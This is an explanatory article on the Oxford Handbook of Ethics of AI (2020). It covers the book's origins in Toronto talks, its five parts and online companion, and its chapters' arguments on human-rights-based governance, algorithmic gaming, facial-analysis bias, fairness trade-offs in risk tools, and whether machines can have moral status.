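# The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI (2020), edited by Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das

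## How the handbook was made and how it is organised

*The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020) is a reference work of 44 chapters on the moral questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises. Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das edited it, and Oxford University Press published it online on 9 July 2020. It has xiv + 881 pages in print, as does the 2021 paperback. Its 59 authors wrote their chapters in 2018 and 2019, before large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text) were widely used by the public.

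AI ethics was a young field when the handbook was published in 2020. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026 revision) dates the first publications on robot and machine ethics to the early 2000s and the first conference on AI ethics to 2012. People in the field ask what AI systems should be allowed to do, what people may do with them, who is responsible for the results, and whether a machine could have moral claims.

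### The editors and the Toronto talks

Dubber is a scholar of criminal law. He directed the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics, an interdisciplinary centre with a large programme of public events, from 2016 to 2022, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *Markus Dubber*. He had already co-edited Oxford handbooks on criminal law, legal history and European legal history. Pasquale, then at the University of Maryland, contributed expertise in the law of algorithms. OUP Canada's catalogue entry for the handbook mentions his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*, on reputation, search and finance. He now teaches at Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Frank Pasquale*. Das is a neurosurgeon at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto who had done research on AI in medicine.

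Dubber came to the subject by accident. At a performance by his daughter's choir he ran into Ajay Agrawal, a management professor who had founded a Toronto programme for start-ups, many of them AI companies. Sorensen (2017) tells the story in the University of Toronto's *The conscience of AI*. Agrawal's circle invited Dubber to its events, and he came away thinking that computer scientists wanted to discuss ethics but often lacked a framework for it. So he opened the Centre's autumn programme with a talk on AI. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, spoke on 11 September 2017 about formal definitions of blameworthiness and intention. About 80 people came, more than double the usual audience, and Dubber turned the single talk into a series and had to start a waiting list. (He was already telling people that he trusted professional judgement more than rules.)

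The next speakers included the philosopher Mark Kingwell, who spoke about "Respect and the Artificial Other" on 25 September, and Das, who spoke about AI in medicine on 17 October, according to the dated list in the Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI in Context 2021-22*. Kingwell later wrote the handbook's chapter on whether sentient AIs are persons, and Das became an editor.

Dubber, Pasquale and Das recall in their *Editors’ Preface* (2020) that the idea for a handbook came late that year, with the working title *Handbook of Ethics of AI in Context*. By the summer of 2018, when the editors sent out invitations, they had dropped "in Context" from the title but kept the idea behind it. The talks continued alongside the work on the handbook. Petra Molnar, Avery Slater, Chelsea Barabas and Nagla Rizk all spoke in Toronto between September 2018 and May 2019, and all four have chapters. Since the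 invitations had already gone out, they probably used the series more to try out material than to win a place in the book.

The Centre also set up an Ethics of AI Lab, though it is unclear exactly when. The Centre for Ethics dates the Lab's work from 2017, but in an article that the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2018) posted in October, Dubber still "envisions" an AI ethics lab with fellowships, courses and an annual conference. Most likely the talks came first and the Lab took them over when it got its name.

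### From workshop papers to chapters

On 1 and 2 March 2019 the Centre for Ethics brought nine contributors to Toronto to present work in progress. The Centre has kept the programme, and comparing it with the final contents gives a fair idea of how the book developed.

| Speaker | Working title in March 2019 | Chapter in the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Judith Donath | Ethics of AI in Context: Society & Culture | Ethical Issues in Our Relationship with Artificial Entities |
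| Tom Slee | Private Sector AI: Ethics and Incentives | The Incompatible Incentives of Private-Sector AI |
| John Basl | The Rights of Artificial Intelligences | AI as a Moral Right-Holder (with Joseph Bowen) |
| Jason Millar | Perspectives on Ethics of AI: Engineering | Social Failure Modes in Technology and the Ethics of AI |
| Anton Korinek | Perspectives on Ethics of AI: Economics | Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence |
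| Avery Slater | Automating Origination | Automating Origination |
| Jason Jackson | Perspectives on Ethics of AI: Political Economy | none |
| Kiel Brennan-Marquez | Public Law & Policy: Notice, Predictability, and Due Process | "Fair Notice" in the Age of AI |
| Ellen Goodman | Smart City Ethics | Smart City Ethics: How "Smart" Challenges Democratic Governance |

The editors handed out topics, and many of the working titles simply name one, such as engineering, economics or public law. The final titles tend to state a thesis. Slee, who worked at the software company SAP, started with "ethics and incentives" and called the incentives "incompatible" in his final title. Titles also changed this way outside the workshop. In the provisional list that OUP Canada printed, Safiya Umoja Noble was down for "Fairness and the Concept of 'Bias'"; she and Matthew Le Bui delivered "We're Missing a Moral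 Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence".

Jackson, who works on urban studies and planning at MIT, is the exception in the table. His talk on a political economy approach to the ethics of AI, which starts from who holds economic power and how institutions distribute it, did not lead to a chapter, and the provisional list does not include one either. Parts of the theme appear in Slee's chapter on company incentives and Rizk's on the "political economy of inclusion" in the Middle East.

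The editors signed their preface in August 2019. They first expected the book to appear early in 2020, then in the spring, and it came out that summer.

### What "contextual" means

The title no longer includes the words "in context", but the editors explain in the *Editors' Preface* that they kept the approach, and give "in context" four senses.

In the first, ethics is one way of judging and steering conduct, alongside law, regulation and policy. The whole range is usually called governance, which also covers technical standards, professional norms and company policy. Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, for example, called in their chapter's provisional title for "legally mandated techniques" to build human rights into the design of systems, so their ethical argument leads directly to a legal proposal.

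The second sense groups AI with the related fields of robotics, Big Data and machine learning, which means building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Brennan-Marquez's chapter shows how close these fields were at the time. The recording of his workshop talk is titled "'Fair Notice' in the Age of Big Data", and the chapter title in the book replaces "Big Data" with "AI".

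Third, the editors wanted the humanities, social sciences and professions included from the start, and not treated as secondary to computer science. Slater, from the University of Toronto's English department, writes about automated creation from a humanities perspective.

The last sense concerns whose conduct can be criticised. The editors include technical experts, venture capitalists, self-regulating professionals, government officials and the general public. Molnar's chapter on migration management fits this sense. Her Toronto talk dealt with automated decisions in Canada's immigration and refugee system, where a government uses the technology and the people affected have little say.

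An approach this wide needs a loose definition of AI, and the editors describe theirs as "inclusive and flexible". It covers topics from limits on particular machine learning applications to the possible status of AI as a form of consciousness with rights and duties. This breadth helps readers see how the questions connect, but "AI" may refer to quite different machines in different chapters, so readers have to check which is meant.

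The editors' other big decision was to ask for original essays. Handbook chapters often summarise the literature, and the editors accepted that mapping existing debate matters. But they put their book nearer the "forward-facing" end of the range and asked for "lively, freestanding essays" that an interested layperson could read. An earlier version of the preface, posted by Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2019), was blunter and contrasted such essays with "mere stocktaking exercises", a phrase the published version drops. In *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook'* (Zulak 2020), Dubber explained that he liked these handbooks for the chance "to define the canon of the field and also shape it".

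The field had few standard works to summarise. The first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of AI, from early 2020, described a field with "few well-established issues and no authoritative overviews". Literature reviews would soon have been out of date, so essays were a reasonable choice. However, no single chapter can be relied on for a neutral account of what people thought in 2019. Each chapter ends with about ten titles for further reading, which helps somewhat.

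### The five parts

Part I has three chapters on what the ethics of AI is and whether it is a subject of its own, a branch of applied ethics, or old ethics in new vocabulary. Joanna Bryson opens with an introduction for people in law and regulation. Thomas Powers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia then examine the field itself in "The Ethics of the Ethics of AI", and Donath writes about how people relate to artificial entities.

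The four chapters of Part II are about who should set the norms and how to make sure they are followed. Yeung and her co-authors wrote one and Slee another. Paula Boddington covers codes and standards, and Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt cover professional norms. In this part, the editors were interested in the tension between the norms of private companies and those of the public.

Part III is the largest, with fourteen chapters on concepts that come up whatever the application. Some concern what people may demand of systems and of those who run them, including Joshua Kroll's chapter on accountability, Nicholas Diakopoulos's on transparency and Timnit Gebru's on race and gender. Others, including those by Basl and Bowen and by Kingwell, concern the machine's own standing. The editors name privacy among the themes of this part, but no chapter has the word in its title. Meg Leta Jones and Elizabeth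 Edenberg's chapter on consent seems the closest.

Part IV has thirteen chapters, each on the ethics of AI from the perspective of a particular discipline or region. Nine are disciplinary, including Benjamin Kuipers on computer science, Korinek on economics and David Gunkel on philosophy. The other four are regional: Chinmayi Arun on the Global South, Danit Gal on East Asia, Rizk on the Middle East and Andrea Renda on Europe.

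Part V has ten chapters on uses of AI and what changes when the general principles are applied in a hospital, on a road or in a court. Bryant Walker Smith writes on transport, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott on the military, and Alessandro Blasimme and Effy Vayena on medicine. Law gets the most space, with four of the ten chapters labelled "Law" in the provisional list: Harry Surden's on basic questions, Barabas's on criminal law, and those by Brennan-Marquez and Molnar. This emphasis is unsurprising, since two of the three editors are law professors and Oxford files the whole book under law.

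The parts overlap in subject. For instance, Pegah Moradi and Karen Levy write about work in Part III, and so do Ifeoma Ajunwa and Rachel Schlund in Part V.

### The online companion, and what became of the Toronto projects

Alongside the book, the Lab published a free website hosted by C4eJ, the Centre's online journal. The site follows the handbook's table of contents, and its main part is an annotated bibliography arranged by chapter. It also has drafts of some chapters (Slater, Arun, Goodman), longer versions of others (Korinek, Barabas), and recorded talks for many.

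Students did most of that work. They came from the Centre's course on the ethics of AI, which took graduate and undergraduate students, and from the Lab's research assistants and affiliates. Dubber told Zulak that the bibliography had more than 800 sources at the launch in July 2020. By the last update, in June 2022, it had more than 900. The credits list fourteen people for the first year and twenty-five for the third.

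A typical entry in the bibliography gives a reference and two or three sentences summarising the work. The list for Kuipers's chapter in C4eJ's *Chapter 22. Perspectives on Ethics of AI* includes both books on the evolution of morality and technical papers on fairness in machine learning. It also includes work newer than the handbook, such as a 2022 study in which Giroux and colleagues found that people were less likely to report an error to an AI or self-service checkout than to a human cashier. The editors chose not to commission literature reviews, and this bibliography was the closest substitute, at least up to 2022.

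Dubber's term as director ended that same year, and the Lab seems not to have lasted much longer. The Centre for Ethics has since moved both the Lab and the handbook to the "Past Projects" menu of its website. The Centre is still active, directed by the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, and has invited applications for fellowships in 2026–27. Its main work on AI is now the Algorithmic Bias in Canada project. The philosopher Karina Vold founded it because few people in the field had a background in critical race studies or the philosophy of race. *When the algorithm is wrong* (Macdonald, 2026) describes the project's concern with racial discrimination by AI systems, including false arrests after faulty face recognition. The project is narrower than the Lab's programme, which covered topics from smart cities to medicine.

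The companion is in a weaker position. The journal that hosted it went dormant and came back in April 2026 under new editors, who announced their plans in C4eJ's *On reviving a journal* (2026). The publisher named in C4eJ's *Legal notice* has an address in Halton Hills, Ontario, and the University does not appear in the notice. The new editors keep older pieces as catalogue entries with links to the Internet Archive and restore full texts where they can. The preface is back in full, but the page for *Toward a Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2019), the March workshop, so far has only a one-line notice that the text is in preparation.

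## What the chapters on governance and law argue

In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 sets of voluntary AI principles and guidelines. They found broad agreement on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but not on what the principles meant or how to put them into practice, according to C4eJournal's *Frameworks & Modes*, the online companion's bibliography for Part II. Some of the handbook's contributors want enforceable law to come next, while others see more promise in the norms of the people who build the systems.

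### Human rights in place of voluntary ethics

Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, argue for governing AI by law instead of relying on companies' codes of ethics. They point out that a company can put whatever it likes into such a code because nobody has settled what "AI ethics" requires. Most codes ignore possible conflicts between principles, and those that mention them offer little help beyond suggesting an ethics expert. The people whose lives the systems affect usually have no say in the code. If the company breaks it, no outside body investigates and nobody gets compensation.

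Good intentions would not fix this, in their view, because a company that slows down for ethical reasons may lose the market to one that doesn't. The first company to win a large user base often keeps it, since a service such as an online map improves as more people use it. They say self-regulation has worked in a few industries, such as American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Another accident at any plant could have ruined every nuclear operator. Technology companies don't share that kind of risk, and may even gain from a rival's scandal.

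This has led to the charge of ethics washing, which means using ethical principles or boards to look responsible while avoiding enforceable rules. Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, called the industry's ethics initiatives a "genius move" because they delayed work on legislation. Yeung and colleagues also refer to "overwhelming evidence" that the industry does not honour its commitments, but their main source is a British parliamentary report on Facebook. Their argument from incentives is more convincing than this evidence about one company.

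They would take the standards from international human rights law instead. Many governments already recognise these rights, and constitutional democracies depend on them. Human rights law also has a method for handling conflicts. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, a state may restrict free expression only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed purpose (such as protecting other people's rights) and goes no further than necessary. Courts hear complaints, and designers can learn from their rulings how the test applies in particular cases.

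Human rights treaties mainly bind states, so ordinary legislation would be needed to impose duties on companies. Yeung and colleagues base their proposed duties on four principles. Under "design and deliberation", developers design for human rights from the start and, where the risk is high, consult the people the system would affect. "Assessment, testing and evaluation" begins with the first proposal and continues after release, when developers must record harmful incidents and publicly register any changes they make in response. "Independent oversight, investigation and sanction" requires a regulator with funding, technical skill and legal powers. "Traceability, evidence and proof" requires developers to keep records that outside experts can audit. The duties fall on developers and operators rather than the machine, which fits Joanna Bryson's argument in Part I against legal personality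 for AI.

The model for this approach is the "safety case", which regulators use for offshore oil drilling. The operator of a rig lists the major hazards, explains how it will control each one, and must persuade the regulator that the plan is good enough. The regulator can reject the plan, and later audits whether the controls work. Employees also take part. The operator has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable about every hazard, so completing the paperwork is not enough. Yeung and colleagues would apply the same process to threats to human rights. For the most sensitive systems, such as facial recognition by governments in public places, the law could require a licence before use.

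The proposal would change every stage of software engineering. Suppose a city wants a program to decide who gets housing benefit. Engineers normally begin with requirements analysis, a list of what the customer, here the city, needs. Under the proposal, they would also have to write down what claimants are owed as holders of rights, such as a way to contest a decision. They would then check the training data and their own framing of the problem for bias.

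The next step is verification, or checking that the software meets its written requirements, sometimes by mathematical proof. Yeung and colleagues thought in 2019 that existing methods could not verify machine learning systems, and expected many years of research before this changed. A proof also requires an exact specification, and nobody has one for freedom of conscience. More therefore depends on validation, or testing whether the system meets people's needs in practice, including through user trials and commissioned cyberattacks.

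After launch, the program would log its decisions so that an auditor could reconstruct them. The city would also have to watch for new uses of the program. For example, COMPAS, an American tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, was meant for decisions after trial, but courts later used it before trial as well.

One objection is that human rights are too abstract to build into software. Yeung and colleagues concede much of this. They expect due process, privacy and non-discrimination to translate fairly well, but call freedom of expression, conscience and association "fiendishly difficult" to hard-wire. According to C4eJournal's summary, Nathalie Smuha argued in a 2020 paper that a human rights approach will fall short unless lawmakers turn the rights into specific rules where appropriate and strengthen enforcement. Yeung and colleagues answer the objection by arguing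 that courts and regulators can keep interpreting a right that engineers cannot fully encode. This seems right, but it means design work will protect some rights much better than others.

Companies could also co-opt human rights law as they did ethics. A company writes its own safety case, and words such as "necessary" leave it room to argue. The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, because their writers set out to show that a system is safe and may stop looking for hazards they have missed. Yeung and colleagues mention her criticism in a footnote. They rely on the regulator to guard against this by demanding better evidence and imposing penalties, which it could not do under a voluntary code. But the regulator must be able to stand up to very large companies, and many governments may struggle to pay for one, including some in the Global South,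 the subject of Chinmayi Arun's chapter.

### How scoring changes behaviour

Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, argues that even an accurate and unbiased system would need outside rules. He says that an algorithm that sorts people also gives them a reason to change, which makes it "an engine, not a camera", a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. He thinks that debates about AI ethics treat an algorithm as a camera and ask whether its picture of the world is fair.

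His example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*. Employers use the ranking to find good graduates, so applicants use it to choose a school. Schools that want the best applicants have to pursue a higher rank, whatever they think of the ranking, and this pursuit comes to dominate much of what they do. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

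Slee gives three conditions for people to game an algorithm: they must be able to change how they present themselves easily enough, the change must affect their score, and the score must matter to them. He calls an algorithm "elastic" when all three hold strongly. An elastic algorithm tends to lose accuracy, because the people it scores no longer behave like the people in its training data. A pilot project will not reveal the problem, since few people game a score that does not yet affect them. Slee expected programs that generate images and text to make gaming easier, and chatbots that help people write job applications now do so.

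To keep an elastic algorithm working, its owner has to set limits, which Slee calls guardrails, on what people may do in response. YouTube Kids shows why these are hard to get right. Its recommendation algorithm rewarded views, so producers tried anything that might attract viewers and copied whatever worked. In 2017 the writer James Bridle reported at least 17 million versions of one nursery-rhyme video, the "Finger Family", and found some of the material around such trends disturbing. After Bridle's essay spread, YouTube invoked its community guidelines and removed channels. One producer, whose removed channel had reached two million viewers, complained that the algorithm had promoted such videos for a year.

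The company has a conflict of interest because it earns money from the behaviour its algorithm encourages and also decides when that behaviour breaks the rules. It can wait to act until the publicity becomes dangerous. Slee makes the same complaint about Airbnb, which presented itself as a community of people sharing their own homes but did not stop hosts from running many listings. When New York threatened restrictions, Airbnb expelled about a thousand of these hosts.

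Slee therefore looks to outside rules. Lawmakers could revisit Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from much of the liability for what users post. They could also separate essential platforms from the services that compete on them, as many countries separate airports from airlines. Slee picked his cases to illustrate gaming, so they don't show how common it is, and he admits that Wikipedia has largely escaped it. But the gaming he describes is a problem for any regulator who relies on measurable targets. If companies had to reach a certain score for human rights compliance, they would have the same reason to game it as the law schools had.

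### The case for professional norms

Dubber objected to rules for a different reason, telling the University of Toronto in 2017 that most would be out of date long before they came into force and would probably be hard to apply to real problems. He preferred to treat AI builders and users as professionals who owe duties to others and have to exercise judgement in their daily work. He found this disquieting because "what's left is you and your attempt to do the right thing".

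Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt defend a more modest version in their chapter. They agree that professional norms can play only a limited part, and the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* (2019) quotes them as saying that such norms are "certainly not sufficient". But these norms grow out of particular kinds of work, and Gasser and Schmitt think accountability can draw on them from below. The handbook's index lists Google's dealings with China and Amazon's facial recognition among the chapter's subjects, and staff at both companies protested over these projects in 2018. Engineers may know about a problem years before a regulator does, and a shared norm gives them grounds to refuse the work.

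The comparison with older professions is discouraging, however. A doctor has a duty to the patient and can lose the right to practise, whereas an AI developer usually works for a company and needs no licence. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when everyone else was working towards a product launch, and they took personal risks by raising concerns. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) found that AI developers' values and political leanings differ significantly from those of the public, so even a sincere professional consensus might not reflect what the public wants.

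These findings support Gasser and Schmitt's caution more than Dubber's hopes. Still, law will not make professional norms redundant. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), regulation that relies on companies' internal compliance depends on the judgement of ethics staff and their power inside the company. Law could increase that power by protecting people who report problems, or by requiring a licence. Sharma (2025) also thinks the problem lies mainly with AI's engineers rather than the technology, and wants to make AI engineering a true profession.

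### Facial analysis and the limits of accuracy

Slee set bias aside as a problem that better algorithms might at least reduce. In *Race and Gender*, a chapter in Part III, Gebru (2019) shows how large that bias could be. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini published tests of commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates ranged from 0% to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 35.5% for darker-skinned women according to the chapter, or 34.7% according to the original paper's abstract.

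Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type rather than race, because racial categories vary between countries and periods, and they looked at skin type and gender together. Gebru explains why they combined the two with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. DeGraffenreid lost because the company employed both women and Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people it hired were men who worked in its factories, so looking at sex or race alone missed the discrimination.

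Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months, so the figures apply to 2018 products, not to facial analysis today. The products also classified gender, whereas police usually need to match a face to a name. Neither point affects Gebru's larger argument that some tools would do harm even if they were accurate. Automatic gender recognition, for example, treats gender as fixed and visible, and may expose a transgender person in public.

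Predictive policing is another of her examples. A national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, California, but police reports of it were concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that a popular program trained on such reports would send more officers to those neighbourhoods. The officers would then make more arrests there, which would become new training data.

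Gebru concludes that people from the affected communities should help decide which systems get built. She harshly criticizes Amazon for funding research on fairness jointly with the US National Science Foundation while selling facial analysis to police, a practice that resembles ethics washing. She also says the company tried to discredit two Black women who had found bias in its product.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

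A tool may not be able to satisfy every kind of fairness at once. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, showed this. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. An example with two groups of 100 people shows how both statements can be true.

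| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| All people whom the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless people whom the tool wrongly flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tool is equally good at catching reoffenders in each group, and its warnings are equally reliable. Yet a harmless member of Group A is four times as likely to get a false warning. Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

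false alarm rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *c* and *v* both at 80%, the first two terms multiply to 0.2. The last term is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B, so their false alarm rates are 20% and 5%. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no false alarms, at least one of the three measures must differ between them.

A court could cut Group A's false alarm rate to 5% and keep 80% of the warnings correct, but the tool would then catch only 10 of the group's 50 reoffenders. If the court could find a tool that still caught 40 with so few false alarms, warnings would be correct about 94% of the time in Group A and 80% in Group B, so a warning would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Which difference to accept is a moral question about who should bear the harm from mistakes, and better engineering cannot answer it.

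### What the tools are for

Chelsea Barabas thinks this debate should start with whether courts ought to predict which individuals are dangerous. *Beyond Bias* (Barabas, 2019), a law-review companion to her chapter, examines two ways of making risk tools fair that both take such prediction for granted. One sets formal criteria like those above, and the other sets standards of good practice for accuracy and transparency. Barabas asks whether the predictions reinforce the punitive practices that produced unequal outcomes in the first place, and make those practices look natural. The figure of 50 reoffenders in Group A, for example, would in practice come from arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where police look.

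In an earlier paper, *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) suggested using machine learning to study what causes crime, so that the state could intervene. For example, a risk tool may give a judge a reason to detain a defendant who is likely to miss a court date, whereas a study of causes might find that he needs a reminder or bus fare. In *We're Missing a Moral Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Le Bui and Safiya Umoja Noble (2020) question how far work on fairness and bias can address the concerns that prompted it.

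Slobogin (2021) defends risk tools against attacks on their accuracy and fairness. He hopes to reduce imprisonment by letting the seriousness of the crime set a range of sentences and having expert parole boards use the tools to decide how long each person serves within it. His proposal shows that risk tools need not be used to punish more harshly, and judges without them also make predictions, which are harder to audit. But he does not answer Barabas's question about purpose, since the tools still measure the danger a person poses and not what might help them. Her question is worth asking even if one rejects her abolitionist conclusion that prisons should be replaced and not just reformed.

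Kiel Brennan-Marquez's chapter concerns fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know what the law demands before they act. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to give such notice. His working title paired notice with predictability, but machine learning can provide predictability without notice. A model may treat similar cases consistently, so that anyone who can run it can predict its results, while weighing hundreds of factors in a way that the people affected could never follow. Telling them the most important factors would help, but would also invite the gaming that Slee describes.

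### From voluntary principles to binding law

Several of these norms have since become law in the European Union. Thomas Burri, an international lawyer, found that ethical frameworks influenced the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, while international law played only a marginal role. His finding counts somewhat against the charge that voluntary ethics merely delayed legislation. Gasser (2024), in *Governing AI With Intelligence*, called the newly approved Act the most comprehensive of the hundreds of AI bills in Europe and the United States.

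For "high-risk" systems, the Act turns familiar principles into duties on data quality, human oversight and transparency. It also requires the kind of logging that Yeung and colleagues wanted, and requires some users to assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights. The Act bans using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, but allows tools that support a human assessment of facts linked to a crime.

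As of late 2026, the Act applies only in part. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

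## What the chapters on agency and moral status argue

Several of the handbook's contributors ask whether a machine could ever be responsible for its actions, and whether people could ever have obligations to it. The AI Act imposes duties on companies and public bodies, not on AI systems.

A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is one to which others can owe moral duties. A healthy adult is both, while a baby or a dog is only a patient. Moral patients have moral status, meaning that how they are treated matters for their own sake. Kicking someone's dog wrongs the dog as well as the owner, whereas scratching a parked car wrongs only the owner.

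The contributors disagree about the moral and legal status of machines. Joanna Bryson wants the law to treat every AI system as a product. John Basl and Joseph Bowen argue that the AI systems of their time had no rights but don't rule out rights for later ones. David Gunkel thinks this way of deciding the question is fundamentally mistaken.

### Why Bryson opposes legal personality for machines

Bryson (2020) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial" means that people made the thing, so by default they are responsible for it. Machine learning doesn't change this, because developers still choose the algorithm and the training data, decide when the system is good enough to release, and can document each choice. Nothing in biology or computer science marks a point where human responsibility has to end, so lawmakers must decide who bears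 it. Bryson would leave it with the people who build, own or operate the system.

*Tool or Colleague?* recounts that in February 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of several legal options for robots, including a status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. A robot that owned money could pay compensation, but Bryson thinks the law exists mainly to dissuade people from doing wrong, and that compensation is secondary. Fines and prison deter people because they dread losing their social standing and years of a finite life. A programmer can write an instruction to avoid jail, but she thinks a programmer cannot build in that dread.

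She imagines fitting a robot with a camera, a timer and a bomb that goes off if the camera detects nobody for ten minutes. The robot's behaviour would not change unless someone also changed its program, though an onlooker might suppose that it minds being alone far more than any human does. A cleverer robot might work out what the bomb would do and change its plans, but it still would not be afraid.

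Courts punish companies even though companies feel nothing, but Bryson argues that this works only to the extent that the people in control suffer when the company does wrong. Criminals sometimes set up a shell company that is designed to fail, so that it takes the blame instead of them. An AI system with its own legal liability would be "the ultimate shell company", because its owner could run a dangerous business in its name and avoid responsibility when people made claims.

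This is a strong argument against making machines liable, but it has little bearing on their moral status. The law can't deter newborn babies either, and they have rights. Bryson's argument about moral status relies more on the fact that people choose what to build. Kant observed that people who treat animals badly are likely to treat humans badly too, and some writers infer that people should be kind to humanlike robots. Bryson infers instead that developers should avoid making robots humanlike. She also suspects that robot rights appeal to members of dominant groups because they would make everyone else's rights less meaningful. That is a guess about motives, and it doesn't settle whether anyone could wrong a machine.

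In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that some possible AI systems would deserve the same moral consideration as humans, because unequal consideration requires a relevant difference and there would be none between these systems and humans. Having a designer doesn't seem to be a sufficient difference. Bryson notes that parents also create new beings, but says they don't choose a child's basic drives. Choosing an AI's drives may increase its makers' responsibility. Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about a human-grade AI whose makers designed it to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for them. People who share that worry and people who share Bryson's could agree not to build such a machine.

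### Basl and Bowen on rights and interests

Basl and Bowen begin with a general theory of rights in *AI As a Moral Right-Holder* (2020). On the interest theory, to have a right is to have an interest weighty enough to place others under a duty. A patient's interest in avoiding pain, for instance, gives a surgeon a duty to use an anaesthetic. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A being has moral rights only if it has interests.
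2. A being has interests only if it has well-being, so that things can go better or worse for it.
3. Current AI systems have no well-being.
4. Therefore current AI systems have no moral rights.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. On the rival will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a lender can demand repayment or forgive the debt. A machine that made real choices might then have rights without having any welfare, but babies would have no rights, which is the usual reason for preferring the interest theory. The interest theory also has difficult cases, such as whether the dead can have rights, which Bowen examines in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*.

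The third premise carries most of the weight, and whether it holds depends on what well-being is.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from pain | Conscious feelings |
| Desire theory | Getting what one wants | Real desires |
| Objective list theory | Goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement | The capacity for at least some of these goods |

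A 2019 program that sorted photographs or played Go was unlikely to qualify under any of the three theories. The case is least clear for desire theory, because a Go program does select moves that lead to victory. But a thermostat also acts to keep a room at 20°C, and hardly anyone thinks a cold house makes it worse off. A desire must therefore involve more than acting to bring about a result. Philosophers disagree about how much more, and the strength of the premise depends on the answer.

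One can also argue that things without minds have interests. Biocentric individualism, which the handbook's index lists among the chapter's topics, is the view that every living thing has a good of its own, so drought is bad for a tree even though the tree feels nothing. Machines have functions too, and a machine with a rusted motor is in some sense worse off. Basl (2014), in *Machines as moral patients we shouldn't care about (yet)*, called such interests "teleo interests" and argued that even if current machines had them, people would not need to take them into account. Most people will agree in the case of a toaster, but anyone who thinks a tree's good matters morally has to explain why a toaster's doesn't.

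The argument doesn't depend on what machines are made of. The index entries for the chapter also include "substrate non-discrimination", the principle that two beings alike in function and experience have the same moral status whether they are made of cells or silicon. Basl and Bowen's conclusion could therefore stop being true as machines change. They expect it to be hard to tell whether future systems have interests, so a company might create a being with rights and never find out. They think this difficulty raises serious ethical problems for some kinds of AI development.

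### Gunkel's relational alternative

Basl and Bowen decide how people should treat a machine by first asking what it is like inside. Gunkel (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, calls this the properties approach and thinks it has failed, because philosophers can't agree on which property matters or what words such as "consciousness" mean, and nobody can observe another being's experience directly. He also sees a moral problem, since whoever picks the qualifying property decides who counts, and people with that power have often used it to exclude others.

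Gunkel takes his alternative from Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher. Levinas held that someone who meets another person face to face is under an obligation before knowing anything about that person's nature. Gunkel extends this idea to machines, arguing that moral standing arises from how people encounter and respond to others.

He calls the approach "radically empirical" because it starts from how people actually deal with machines. The index entries for this discussion include bomb-disposal robots and research that treats computers as social actors. In one well-known experiment, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did, much as they might with a colleague.

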